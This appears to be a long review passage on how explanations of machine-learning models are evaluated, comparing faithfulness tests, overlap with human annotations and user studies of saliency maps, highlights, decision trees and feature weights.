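Fayyaz and colleagues tested faithfulness by masking the words the model had named and checking whether its predicted label changed. By this test, self-explanations were less faithful than the attribution methods. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested whether a model's later answers were consistent with three kinds of self-explanation. The results depended heavily on the model and the dataset, and the study concludes that self-explanations cannot generally be trusted.

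Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such tests suit language models. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and removing a comma can change its answer. It may also keep predicting a sentiment after researchers delete every word that expresses one, because it relies on what it learned in training. That last result can still count against an explanation. If the explanation cites "tedious" but the model gives the same label without it, the word was at least not necessary for that label.

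*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence that a model's self-explanations carry some information about how it behaves. Other language models predicted the model's behaviour with and without these explanations. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But the predictors were models rather than people, and the gain does not depend on whether the explanations resemble human ones.

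Researchers could also check how much of a self-explanation's plausibility comes from the answer alone. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) suggests comparing language models that explain human decisions with a system that is told the decision and writes reasons for it. Similarly, researchers could show a second model only the question and the first model's answer. If the second model wrote equally plausible reasons, plausibility would be no evidence about how the first model had reached its answer.

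### Agreement against comprehensiveness

The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* measured agreement with annotators and faithfulness on the same explanations. It compared highlighting single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases, where each pair links two parts of the input, such as a claim and its evidence. It made this comparison 12 times, once for each combination of two models (BERT and BART), two tasks (FEVER and SNLI, which e-SNLI extends with human explanations) and three techniques for computing importance scores.

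The thesis measured two aspects of faithfulness. An explanation is comprehensive if removing the highlighted words changes the model's label, and sufficient if the model gives the same label when it sees only those words. Each form had the same number of words. The agreement counts below come from the thesis's published scores for individual words.

| Number of comparisons out of 12 | Single words | Pairs of words | Pairs of phrases |
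|---|---|---|---|
| Most comprehensive | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Highest agreement with annotators | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Agreement below the random baseline | 10 | 4 | 5 |

Single words were most often the most comprehensive form of explanation, but they never agreed best with annotators and usually agreed less than a random selection did. Pairs of phrases showed the opposite pattern. In at least 8 of the 12 comparisons, a researcher who chose the form that agreed best with annotators would have missed the most comprehensive one.

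Part of this trade-off comes from the form of the explanations. A phrase includes words that make it readable but have little effect on the label, so removing it affects the prediction less than removing the same number of carefully chosen single words. On FEVER, the human annotators had also marked pairs of phrases, which favours explanations in the same form. But pairs of phrases were the most sufficient form in 7 of the 12 comparisons, so agreement with the annotators did not conflict with every aspect of faithfulness.

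The hate speech experiments by Muscato and colleagues give weak evidence of the same pattern. On the English posts, models with a higher area under the precision-recall curve tended to have less comprehensive explanations, with a correlation of −0.28. With only about ten configurations, this could easily be chance.

### Replies to the objection

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend allowing several valid rationales in subjective tasks, which makes overlap scores fairer when annotators disagree. But those rationales still contain only human reasons. However many people annotate the DVD review, few will mark "DVD", and an explanation that highlights "tedious" and "dull" will still score well even though the model ignored both words. Allowing several rationales makes overlap a better measure of plausibility, but overlap still doesn't measure whether an explanation describes the model accurately.

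People can't use an explanation they don't understand, however faithful it is. Herrewijnen and colleagues make this point about explanations too technical to support a decision. This is another defence of overlap scores, but an explanation can be easy to understand without resembling what a person would have said. "The model labelled this review negative because it mentions a DVD" is clear, yet its overlap with the human annotation is 0. Wang and Wang consider implausible explanations the really useful ones, because they can reveal what is wrong with a model. The need for clarity is a reason to test whether people can use explanations, which overlap scores don't measure. Herrewijnen and colleagues would go further and judge self-explanations by whether they help people act, but they add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

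Overlap is more useful for checking the model's reasons once researchers have shown separately that the explanation is faithful. In the table for the DVD review, only the two faithful rows then remain, and their scores correctly distinguish the model that uses a sensible cue from the one that uses a spurious cue. A low score is now evidence of a problem with the model rather than the explanation, although overlap still doesn't measure how well anyone understands the model.

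The audit is reliable only to the extent that there is good evidence the explanations are faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third criterion called infidelity can rank the same two explanations differently, so researchers have to justify their choice of test. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be faithful everywhere, and propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or type of input. A method might be faithful enough to audit a film-review model but not a question-answering model.

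The audit also requires that nobody has trained the model to match the annotations. After such training, a high score may show only that the training changed the saliency maps, as it did with the pictures of clothing.

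## Whether overlap with annotations predicts help to users

An overlap score could still be useful if explanations that resemble human reasons help people more, whether or not they describe the model accurately. Researchers can test this by comparing the scores with how well people do a task with the same explanations.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people and 11 machine learning researchers to judge whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. The classifier was ResNet-34, a convolutional network that labels about 73 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. Each person judged 30 photographs. Some of the lay people saw pictures from ImageNet's 1,000 categories of objects and animals, and the others saw pictures of dogs from 120 breeds.

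Everyone saw the predicted label and the classifier's confidence in it. Most people also saw one type of explanation:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the label its highest score
- a heatmap from a salient-object detector, a separate network trained to mark the most eye-catching object in a picture
- the three training photographs with the predicted label that ResNet-34 represented most similarly to the picture

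For each dataset, the researchers chose 150 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly and 150 that it had mislabelled. They altered another 150 almost invisibly so that the classifier would fail. The last two columns leave out the altered photographs.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet: correct judgements | Dogs: correct judgements | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
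|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Salient object | 72.1% | 61.7% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with similar photographs than with Grad-CAM or the salient-object heatmap, and the three heatmaps did not differ significantly. On dogs, people did significantly worse with similar photographs or extremal perturbation than with the confidence alone. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent, better than the average in any dog condition.

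The last two columns suggest why some explanations made people worse at the task. When people accepted right labels more often, they tended to reject wrong ones less often. The explanations mostly changed how willing people were to agree with the classifier, and did little to help them tell right labels from wrong ones. Few lay people know the difference between two similar breeds of mountain dog, and a heatmap that covers the animal's whole body doesn't show which feature distinguishes them.

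Accepting more of the classifier's labels helps when the classifier is usually right. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be if the unaltered photographs appeared in their natural proportions. For comparison, they calculated the accuracy of a rule that accepts a label whenever the classifier's confidence is above a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8 per cent of the time, people who saw only the confidence 84.8 per cent, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8 per cent. On dogs, the rule was right 81.1 per cent of the time, and people did worse whether they saw only the confidence or any of the heatmaps.

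Similar photographs were the only explanation with which people did better than the rule on dogs, scoring 82.9 per cent, although this explanation was among the worst in the main comparison. The classifier labels about 71 per cent of the dog photographs correctly with high confidence, and people who saw similar photographs accepted 97 per cent of those labels. The same explanation can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on how many classifier errors the researchers include.

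The machine learning researchers judged only ImageNet photographs. The six who saw similar photographs were right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 68.0 per cent for the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. These groups are too small to show much about experts, but there was no sign that heatmaps helped them more than they helped lay people.

### Three overlap scores and how they disagree

Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with three scores, all of which use a box that an annotator drew around the object:

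- The pointing game counts a hit if the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the box or, in the software they used, within 15 pixels of it.
- IoU applies a cut-off to the heatmap and compares the highlighted area with the box.
- Weakly supervised localisation draws a second box around the highlighted area and counts a hit if the IoU of the two boxes is above 0.5. The name refers to finding objects with a network that learned only from labels, without any boxes.

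Suppose a dog's box is 100 pixels wide and 80 high. Two invented heatmaps get opposite results:

| Highlighted area | Pointing game | IoU | Weakly supervised localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 40-by-40 square on the dog's face | Hit | 0.20 | Miss |
| The whole box and 40 more columns of grass, brightest 30 pixels outside the box | Miss | 0.71 | Hit |

The heatmap of the face would probably be more useful to someone trying to recognise the breed, but it fails on localisation because it leaves out most of the dog.

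### A correlation of 0.22 at best

For each dataset, Nguyen and colleagues took the 150 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly and correlated each heatmap's score with the accuracy of the people who had seen it.

| Heatmaps | IoU | Localisation | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM on dogs, extremal perturbation on both datasets | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 |

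Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy (0.22 squared). People often made the right decision when the heatmap barely overlapped with the object.

However, the test had little chance of finding a strong relationship. Only about two people judged each photograph with a given type of heatmap, so the accuracy for one photograph was usually 0, 50 or 100 per cent. People were also right about most of these photographs. The published percentages for Grad-CAM on ImageNet imply 33 wrong answers out of 304, so at least 117 of the 150 photographs had no wrong answers, which left no differences in accuracy among them for a heatmap score to predict.

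Using only photographs that the classifier labelled correctly also leaves out the cases where help matters most. Nguyen and colleagues had a good reason to do this, because the boxes mark the object named by the true label. If the classifier calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, there is no lorikeet to draw a box around. But since the right answer was then always to accept the label, the correlations show only whether overlap goes with more agreement, not whether it helps people catch errors.

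The boxes are also a poor substitute for human rationales, because a box includes the background in its corners and gives a dog's back the same weight as its face. The graded masks of Mohseni and colleagues matched people's ratings more closely than object outlines did, so they might also predict accuracy somewhat better.

Applying a cut-off to a saliency map removes information that people can see. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked people whether saliency maps fitted the objects in photographs. The answers depended on whether the map appeared as a plain mask, contour lines or a heatmap. People were also more willing to accept maps that spread beyond the object than maps that covered too little of it. A map twice the size of the object and a map of half the object can both have an IoU of 0.5, but people would probably judge the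 larger one a better fit.

The small positive correlation for Grad-CAM may come from the photographs rather than the heatmaps. A large object in plain view is easier for people to recognise and for a heatmap to cover. Nguyen and colleagues could have checked this by correlating the same overlap scores with the accuracy of people who saw no heatmap. If that correlation had also been about 0.2, overlap would have reflected how easy the photograph was.

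The study therefore gives no support to the idea that overlap predicts help, but it is weaker evidence that the two are unrelated.

### A heatmap that ignores the classifier

The salient-object detector had no access to ResNet-34 or its label. It produces the same heatmap whether the classifier labels a photograph of a dog "beagle" or "teapot", so the heatmap can't explain the prediction. People still did about as well with the detector as with Grad-CAM (72.1 against 72.6 per cent on ImageNet, and 61.7 against 60.6 per cent on dogs).

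Grad-CAM's information about the classifier therefore made no detectable difference to these decisions, though the heatmaps may still have contained it. People who saw only the classifier's confidence did equally well, so neither heatmap gave users an overall advantage. Deciding whether a photograph shows a beagle may not require knowing which parts of it the classifier used.

In the estimates for natural proportions, people shown any of the three heatmaps were about 6 to 8 points ahead of the confidence rule on ImageNet, while those shown only the confidence were 4 points ahead. Some of the apparent benefit of heatmaps therefore appeared even with a heatmap that contained no information about the classifier. A researcher who compared Grad-CAM only with no heatmap could have mistaken that benefit for evidence that people were learning from the explanation.

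For images of dogs, people shown the salient-object heatmap rejected wrong labels most often. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to poor heatmaps, which made people more likely to reject any label. A bad explanation can improve decisions in this way if the classifier is often wrong.

A heatmap made without using the classifier is also a useful control for overlap scores, because a detector trained to cover the main object could score well against a box around that object without explaining any classifier.

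### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

In *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can use explanations to spot errors when they can't rely on prior knowledge. The researchers hid the names of the predicted categories and used many photographs of bird species that most people can't tell apart. The 19 studies, each with 50 Mechanical Turk workers, covered two kinds of heatmap and two methods that match parts of a photograph to patches from training images.

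In one task, workers saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. On average, they found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing (54 to 67 per cent across methods and datasets), compared with about 71 per cent for correct predictions. The explanations therefore contained some information about whether the model was right, but not much.

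Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning people tend to believe a prediction once they have an explanation for it. But the experiment can't show that the explanations caused the belief, because nobody judged predictions without them. People who lean towards "correct" when they are unsure would produce the same pattern. Kim and colleagues left out a condition without explanations because, with the names hidden, workers would have had no basis for judging.

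The other main task makes this tendency less of a problem. Workers saw four possible predictions for one photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to choose the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Grad-CAM | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% |

When the model had got a bird wrong, workers did hardly better than chance at finding the correct species from the heatmaps.

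Kim and colleagues also scored the Grad-CAM heatmaps with IoU and two versions of the pointing game. The scores had almost no correlation with workers' confidence in a prediction. Mohseni and colleagues had found a moderate correlation between overlap and people's ratings, but their workers knew which object the heatmap was meant to explain and rated how well it did so. Overlap may therefore partly predict how highly people rate an explanation, but not whether they believe the predicted label.

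With Grad-CAM on ImageNet, workers were 2 to 3 points less accurate when they were told the true category. Kim and colleagues suggest that workers who knew the category looked for the heatmap that best covered the object, which was a poor guide to the correct prediction. With 50 workers per study, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

### Human-made highlights in question answering

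The most direct test is to give people human rationales as explanations and check whether they make better decisions. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) did this in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, using questions about short passages of text. They first asked 40 people to answer questions and explain their answers, often by highlighting the supporting words.

Another 136 people then judged whether eight answers each were correct, half of which were wrong. Some saw the human highlights, and others saw the 15 highest-scoring words from integrated gradients or from a version of layerwise relevance propagation (LRP), both applied to the language model BERT. The machine explanations overlapped little with the human ones, giving the words that people had highlighted an average score of only about 0.2 out of 1. Everyone believed that an AI had produced the answers and explanations.

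| Highlights | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| LRP | 72.5% |
| Human | 71.9% |
| Only the answer itself | 71.7% |

People rated the human highlights as significantly more helpful than either machine map, with a gap of 1.2 points on a five-point scale for integrated gradients. They also answered significantly faster with the human highlights than with integrated gradients. The human highlights would therefore have scored better than integrated gradients on both overlap and response time, but people were about 9 percentage points less accurate with them. That difference was not statistically significant, and with only 15 or 16 people per condition, the study could have missed a real effect in either direction.

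Pafla and colleagues suggest that people checked the answers more carefully when the highlights were less convincing. People who trusted the AI less tended to be more accurate (correlation −0.38). This result depends on the study's design, because half of the answers were wrong and so suspicion helped. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time, the same suspicion would mostly lead people to reject correct answers.

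The human highlights also explained people's own answers, and some of the wrong answers differed between conditions, so the experiment compares convincing highlights with less convincing ones, not two explanations of the same output. People rated highlights that marked only the answer about as highly as the human ones, so the human highlights may have appealed to them just by showing where to look.

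An earlier experiment on question answering gives one type of overlap score some support. *F1 is Not Enough!* (2020) compared three models that select sentences from Wikipedia articles to support their answers. Forty people judged whether answers were correct, with each person seeing 25 questions answered by one model or by human annotators. The models' selections had these scores against the sentences that annotators had marked:

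| Model | F1 | Recall | Users' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 79.3% | 85.3% | Lowest |
| Model that discards unselected sentences before answering | 80.1% | 85.5% | Middle |
| Model with an extra penalty during training | 75.6% | 93.3% | Highest |

The model with the lowest F1 helped users most. Ranking the models by recall, however, gives the same order as ranking them by users' accuracy. This makes sense for someone checking an answer, since a missing fact can make the check impossible, while an extra sentence only adds reading time. But three models can appear in only six orders, and the study compared users' accuracy with 19 scores, so we would expect some to match by chance. The models also gave different answers, which could have affected users' accuracy too.

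### When saliency maps help

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of these, 47 included a comparison without a map. A study could report several outcomes, for example for different types of image:

| Outcome in at least one comparison | Studies out of 47 |
|---|---|
| The map helped | 26 |
| The map made no difference | 33 |
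| The map did harm | 14 |

These counts don't measure how large or consistent the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests. The pattern across tasks is more informative than the totals.

Saliency maps helped most consistently when people had to find a fault in the model, such as reliance on a cue that happened to go with a label in the training pictures. They also helped people learn to tell similar species apart when used as feedback during training. In both cases, people needed to know where to look, which is all a saliency map can show. When people only had to classify a picture, Müller found no convincing evidence that maps helped, whether with everyday objects or medical scans. In a study by Sayres and colleagues, maps helped doctors when a disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients.

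The task also affected which predictions the maps helped with. People looking for faults in a model benefited mostly when its prediction was wrong, whereas people classifying pictures benefited, if at all, when the prediction was right.

Several of the reviewed studies deliberately gave people maps that highlighted irrelevant areas. This tests overlap better than a correlation does, because the researchers control the quality of the map while keeping the task the same. Highlighting irrelevant areas usually made little difference. Chu and colleagues asked people to guess the age of faces and found that distorted maps did no more harm than normal ones. But the normal maps had not helped either, so the distortion had no benefit to remove. Maehigashi and colleagues found that well-placed maps could be a disadvantage because people agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong.

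Ray and colleagues, however, found that maps helped when people had rated them highly and lowered performance when people had rated them poorly. Müller also notes that when people had to predict the model's output, a map made without using the classifier did worse than a real one, so the similar results for Grad-CAM and the salient-object detector shouldn't be assumed to hold for that task.

### Tests with newer models

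As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated Nguyen and colleagues' correlation analysis with a current model. Doing so would require care, because many image models are now transformers, which lack the convolutional layers Grad-CAM was designed for. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that researchers have adapted Grad-CAM to transformers in several ways, and that the resulting heatmaps don't necessarily explain the same thing. An overlap score for one adaptation may therefore be a poor guide to another.

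Recent user studies still give mixed results. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, a 2025 study of people working with a classifier, experts who saw named concepts were right 75 per cent of the time, and those who also saw saliency maps were right 81.7 per cent of the time. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Among lay people, the model's accuracy mattered most.

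*HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought; Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights written by large language models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. The model repeats the question with the key facts marked, then marks the same facts where they appear in its answer. It learns what to mark from examples based on human annotations, in which a fact counts as key if the question can't be answered without it. The highlights are therefore designed to resemble human ones, but they don't show what the model relied on.

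With the highlights, people checking answers under a time limit took 47 seconds instead of 62 and were better at recognising correct answers. But when an answer was wrong, the highlights tended to make them believe it was right. Someone measuring only response time would have concluded that the highlights were a clear improvement.

A test of a model that answers questions about scanned documents had better results. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), people could reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones using the model's visual explanations, and they could often work out the correct answer from the explanation alone. The marked area of a document can contain the answer itself, so people can check the model's answer by reading it. Someone who doesn't know a dog's breed can't check the model's answer this way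 from a heatmap over the dog.

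## Whether correct explanations help people predict the model

People can often judge whether a label is right without knowing how the model reached it. Predicting the model's output is a closer test of understanding, because people have to be right about what the model does. They can respond quickly, and the explanations can closely match human annotations, even when their predictions are wrong.

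The film-review experiments showed two ways that prediction accuracy can still mislead. People can predict an accurate model's output just by knowing how to do the task, or they can infer the model's label from the explanation.

### Heatmaps with four levels of correctness

The experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* avoided both problems. The researchers preregistered it by publishing their hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan before collecting data. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, a site for paid online studies.

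Participants saw line graphs and predicted whether an AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. The researchers generated each line from 200 random steps up or down, then added a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B. This feature was 30 points long and could appear anywhere on the line. The random steps produced similar peaks and valleys, so people needed a heatmap to know where to look. The heatmap didn't show whether the feature was a peak or a valley, so it couldn't reveal the class by itself.

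The study used no real AI. The researchers set the labels themselves, so they knew which part of the line determined each label and could shift the heatmap away from it by a chosen amount. At 85 per cent correctness, 85 per cent of the highlighted stretch covered that part and the rest covered neighbouring points. Correctness here means overlap with what determined the output rather than with human annotations.

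Each participant saw heatmaps at only one level of correctness. They made 20 training predictions, each followed by the AI's actual classification, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. The heatmap was visible throughout. The IoU values below are calculated from the size of the shift alone, without the random noise that the researchers added to every heatmap.

| Correctness | Approximate IoU | Participants | Average correct out of 20 | Named the right pattern afterwards |
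|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 51 | 13.8 | 14 |
| 85% | 0.74 | 51 | 12.5 | 17 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 50 | 10.9 | 4 |
| 55% | 0.38 | 48 | 10.5 | 2 |

Guessing would give a score of 10 out of 20. Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70 per cent correctness than with fully correct heatmaps (95 per cent confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2), and 16.5 points lower at 55 per cent (9.0 to 24.0). At 85 per cent, the estimated drop was 6.6 points, but the comparison was inconclusive because the data were compatible with anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

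People did little better than guessing with a heatmap that was 70 per cent correct, even though it would count as a match under the IoU threshold of 0.5 that *ERASER* uses for text. One possible reason is that a shifted heatmap covers one side of a peak and part of the line next to it, which can look like a trend.

### A threshold or a floor

Accuracy was only 1.9 points lower with explanations that were 55 per cent correct than with those that were 70 per cent correct, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. They interpret this as suggesting a threshold between 70 and 100 per cent correctness, below which further errors in the explanation make no difference.

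But people shown explanations that were 70 per cent correct scored only 4.4 points above chance, so their accuracy could not have fallen another 10 points unless they did worse than guessing. The estimated drops from 100 to 85 per cent and from 85 to 70 per cent were also similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points. The results therefore fit a steady decline that stops at chance as well as they fit a threshold. An easier task would leave more room for accuracy to fall, which would help distinguish the two.

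The participants were also split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 got at least 16 predictions right, while many of the others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who did well, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

It is unclear why so many people failed even with perfect heatmaps. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the heatmap, for instance by saying that the AI "focused on the hot areas". They may not have examined the line underneath.

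Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. The simulated AI also always followed the true rule, so any explanation that was right about the AI was also right about the task. In the earlier example of a model that relies on the word "DVD", an explanation that highlights "DVD" would be right about the model but wrong about the task. The researchers suggest studying such cases by varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately.

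### Rated and demonstrated understanding

After the test, participants rated five statements about the explanations. In the group shown fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40 per cent of the group whose heatmaps were 70 per cent correct and 37 per cent of the group whose heatmaps were 55 per cent correct, although nobody in either of those groups had scored above 15 out of 20.

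The five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with prediction accuracy (at most 0.24). Answers to a questionnaire can therefore be consistent with one another without measuring whether people can predict the model.

The ratings were more strongly correlated with people's scores when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43). Even then, they were almost unrelated to score among the 28 people who scored below 16 (−0.15 to 0.10). These are the people a designer would most want to identify. However, the subgroup is small, and looking only at low scorers tends to weaken any correlation with the score.

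People's descriptions of the rule didn't always match their predictions either. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named peaks or valleys, 9 named something else and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have learned to associate shapes with classes without being able to put this into words, and a person may be able to predict a model while holding a wrong belief about how it works. At 85 per cent correctness, 9 of the 17 people who named the right pattern scored below 16, perhaps because some mentioned "peaks" without fully understanding the rule.

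### Removing the explanation before the test

Many real explanations depend on the predicted label, so they can reveal it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this by training people with explanations and testing them without any. Participants saw five images, each with the classifier's prediction and a heatmap, then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images. They did this three times, with five more training images each time, and could look back at the training examples during the test so that memory mattered less.

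An explanation that only encodes the label is useless in this design, because people already see the label during training and see no explanations during the test. To succeed, they have to learn something that applies to new images.

Colin and colleagues measure the benefit by dividing one group's accuracy by another's:

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

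A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. The overall score combines the three test sessions.

The researchers collected data from 1,150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed 723 across three experiments, with about 30 people per condition. The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves but had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third distinguished kit foxes from red foxes. In the first and third experiments, the researchers chose images so that the classifier was wrong half the time. Someone who only recognised the animal would match the classifier on half of them.

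The table averages the published accuracies over the three sessions.

| Heatmap during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Made without the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| Smooth gradient | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
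| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

On huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM had a utility of 82.5/61.6, or 1.34, and occlusion and smooth gradient also helped significantly. On leaves, the three gradient methods in the table helped significantly, while no method helped on foxes.

The heatmap made without the classifier marks whatever stands out in a picture. Colin and colleagues conclude that it is worse than no explanation, but people's accuracy with it was only 3 to 4 points lower on dogs and foxes, and slightly higher on leaves. The comparison with Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves is more informative. Nguyen and colleagues had found that people judged labels about as well with a classifier-free heatmap as with Grad-CAM. When people had to predict the classifier instead, they were 24 points more accurate with Grad-CAM, which contains information about the classifier.

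The failure on foxes may have occurred because heatmaps show where the important features are but not what they are. For example, a heatmap can show that the classifier used the ears but not whether it responded to pointed or rounded ones. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. However, they had only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

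They measured faithfulness too, by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and recording how far the classifier's score fell. More faithful methods were not more useful, and if anything were slightly less so. This seems to conflict with the experiment on line graphs, where more correct heatmaps helped. But those heatmaps differed only in position, whereas methods such as Grad-CAM and the gradient also produce maps that look very different. Deleting pixels is also only a proxy for faithfulness. (*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes the participants in the earlier study as predicting from explanations, but they had none during the test.)

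Removing the explanation makes the test harder than some real uses. A doctor who always has a decision tree on screen doesn't need to remember it.

### Rules, weights and changes to the input

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested the same people with and without the explanation on screen. The 340 participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes. The researchers called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about good wine or poisonous mushrooms. Another 300 people were excluded for failing questions about the instructions, so the results cover only about half of those who tried.

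One group saw a decision tree. Another saw a weight for each attribute, and could multiply each weight by the attribute's value and add the results to get a positive or negative total. A third group saw one or the other at random. Both explanations were simplified imitations of the network, and they matched its output on 90 per cent of the selected cases.

Participants first made 40 predictions, half of them without the explanation, and saw the network's answer after each one. They were right 78.7 per cent of the time on mushrooms and 74.8 per cent on wine when they could see the tree, but only 63.9 per cent on both when they couldn't. Hiding the weights made no significant difference to accuracy.

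Rawshan and colleagues conclude that trees are harder to remember than weights. However, people could have ignored the weights and learned from the network's answers, in which case they would do equally well with and without the weights. A group that never saw an explanation, like the one in the heatmap experiments, would have helped to show whether people remembered the weights or learned from the answers.

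Neither the tree nor the weights worked better overall as an explanation. On mushrooms, people with a visible explanation did better with the tree than with weights (78.7 against 65.6 per cent). On wine, people without a visible explanation did better if they had learned from weights rather than the tree (72.3 against 63.9 per cent).

In the second part of the study, participants answered counterfactual questions by changing one attribute just enough to change the network's output. They received no feedback. On wine, the weights group succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time and the tree group 26.8 per cent. The two groups didn't differ significantly on mushrooms. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for prediction, where guessing is right half the time, but they show that people who can often predict an output may not know what would change it.

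Rawshan and colleagues had identified seven reasoning strategies by asking 24 students to think aloud. When shown weights, some students did rough arithmetic, while others noted only which attributes made which class more likely. When shown a tree, students followed the path from the top. For counterfactual questions, some changed an attribute's value to cross a threshold in the tree, and some repeated a change they had made earlier, whether or not it suited the new case.

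The researchers built these strategies into CoXAM, a computer simulation of a person using an explanation. It chooses among strategies by weighing success against time:

value = probability of success − cost per second × time

CoXAM's accuracy correlated with the participants' accuracy across conditions, at 0.91 for predictions and 0.72 for counterfactual questions. The researchers had fitted its settings to the same participants' answers, so these correlations don't show that it could predict how new people would do.

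The simulation does illustrate the difference between understanding an explanation and understanding the model. On the wine data, when simulated users moved an attribute across a threshold in a tree they could see, they changed the tree's output 61.3 per cent of the time but the network's only 33.2 per cent. If a tree splits at 11 per cent alcohol, raising a wine's alcohol content from 10.9 to 11.1 per cent may change the tree's prediction, but the network may have no boundary there.

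### Guessing labels from the highest-scoring words

In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) showed 800 workers from the Japanese site Lancers only the explanation, which was the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words that a saliency method had scored highest. Dots replaced the rest of the text. The workers had to say whether a film review was positive or negative, or which of four topics a news article was about, and they could answer "I don't know". Five workers judged each set of words, and the most common answer counted.

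The researchers compared this answer with the true label, not with the output of the model, a version of BERT. For half of the workers this made no difference, because BERT had labelled all their texts correctly. The table shows those workers' results on film reviews for five of the eight conditions. The score is an average of accuracy that gives more weight to the harder tasks, which usually had fewer words. The other two columns come from earlier papers, which used similar but not identical models.

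| Method | Workers' score | Overlap with human rationales | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 82.3% | not available | 0.17 |
| Gradient | 79.5% | 0.385 | 0.11 |
| Attention, all layers | 78.5% | 0.417 | 0.28 |
| Random words | 42.9% | 0.259 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 39.0% | 0.280 | 0.32 |

The overlap scores roughly agree with the workers' results. Attention and the gradient did much better than LIME and random words in both. Comprehensiveness, which measures how far the model's confidence drops without the highlighted words, differs most from the workers' results on LIME. LIME scored best on this measure, but workers did worst with it. Three other automatic scores matched the workers' ranking exactly, though each covered only two or three of the methods.

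Overlap with human annotations unsurprisingly agreed with the workers' results, because annotators mark words that suggest a label and the workers had to guess the label from such words. Both results depend on how clearly the words suggest a label to a reader, who doesn't need to know how BERT uses them.

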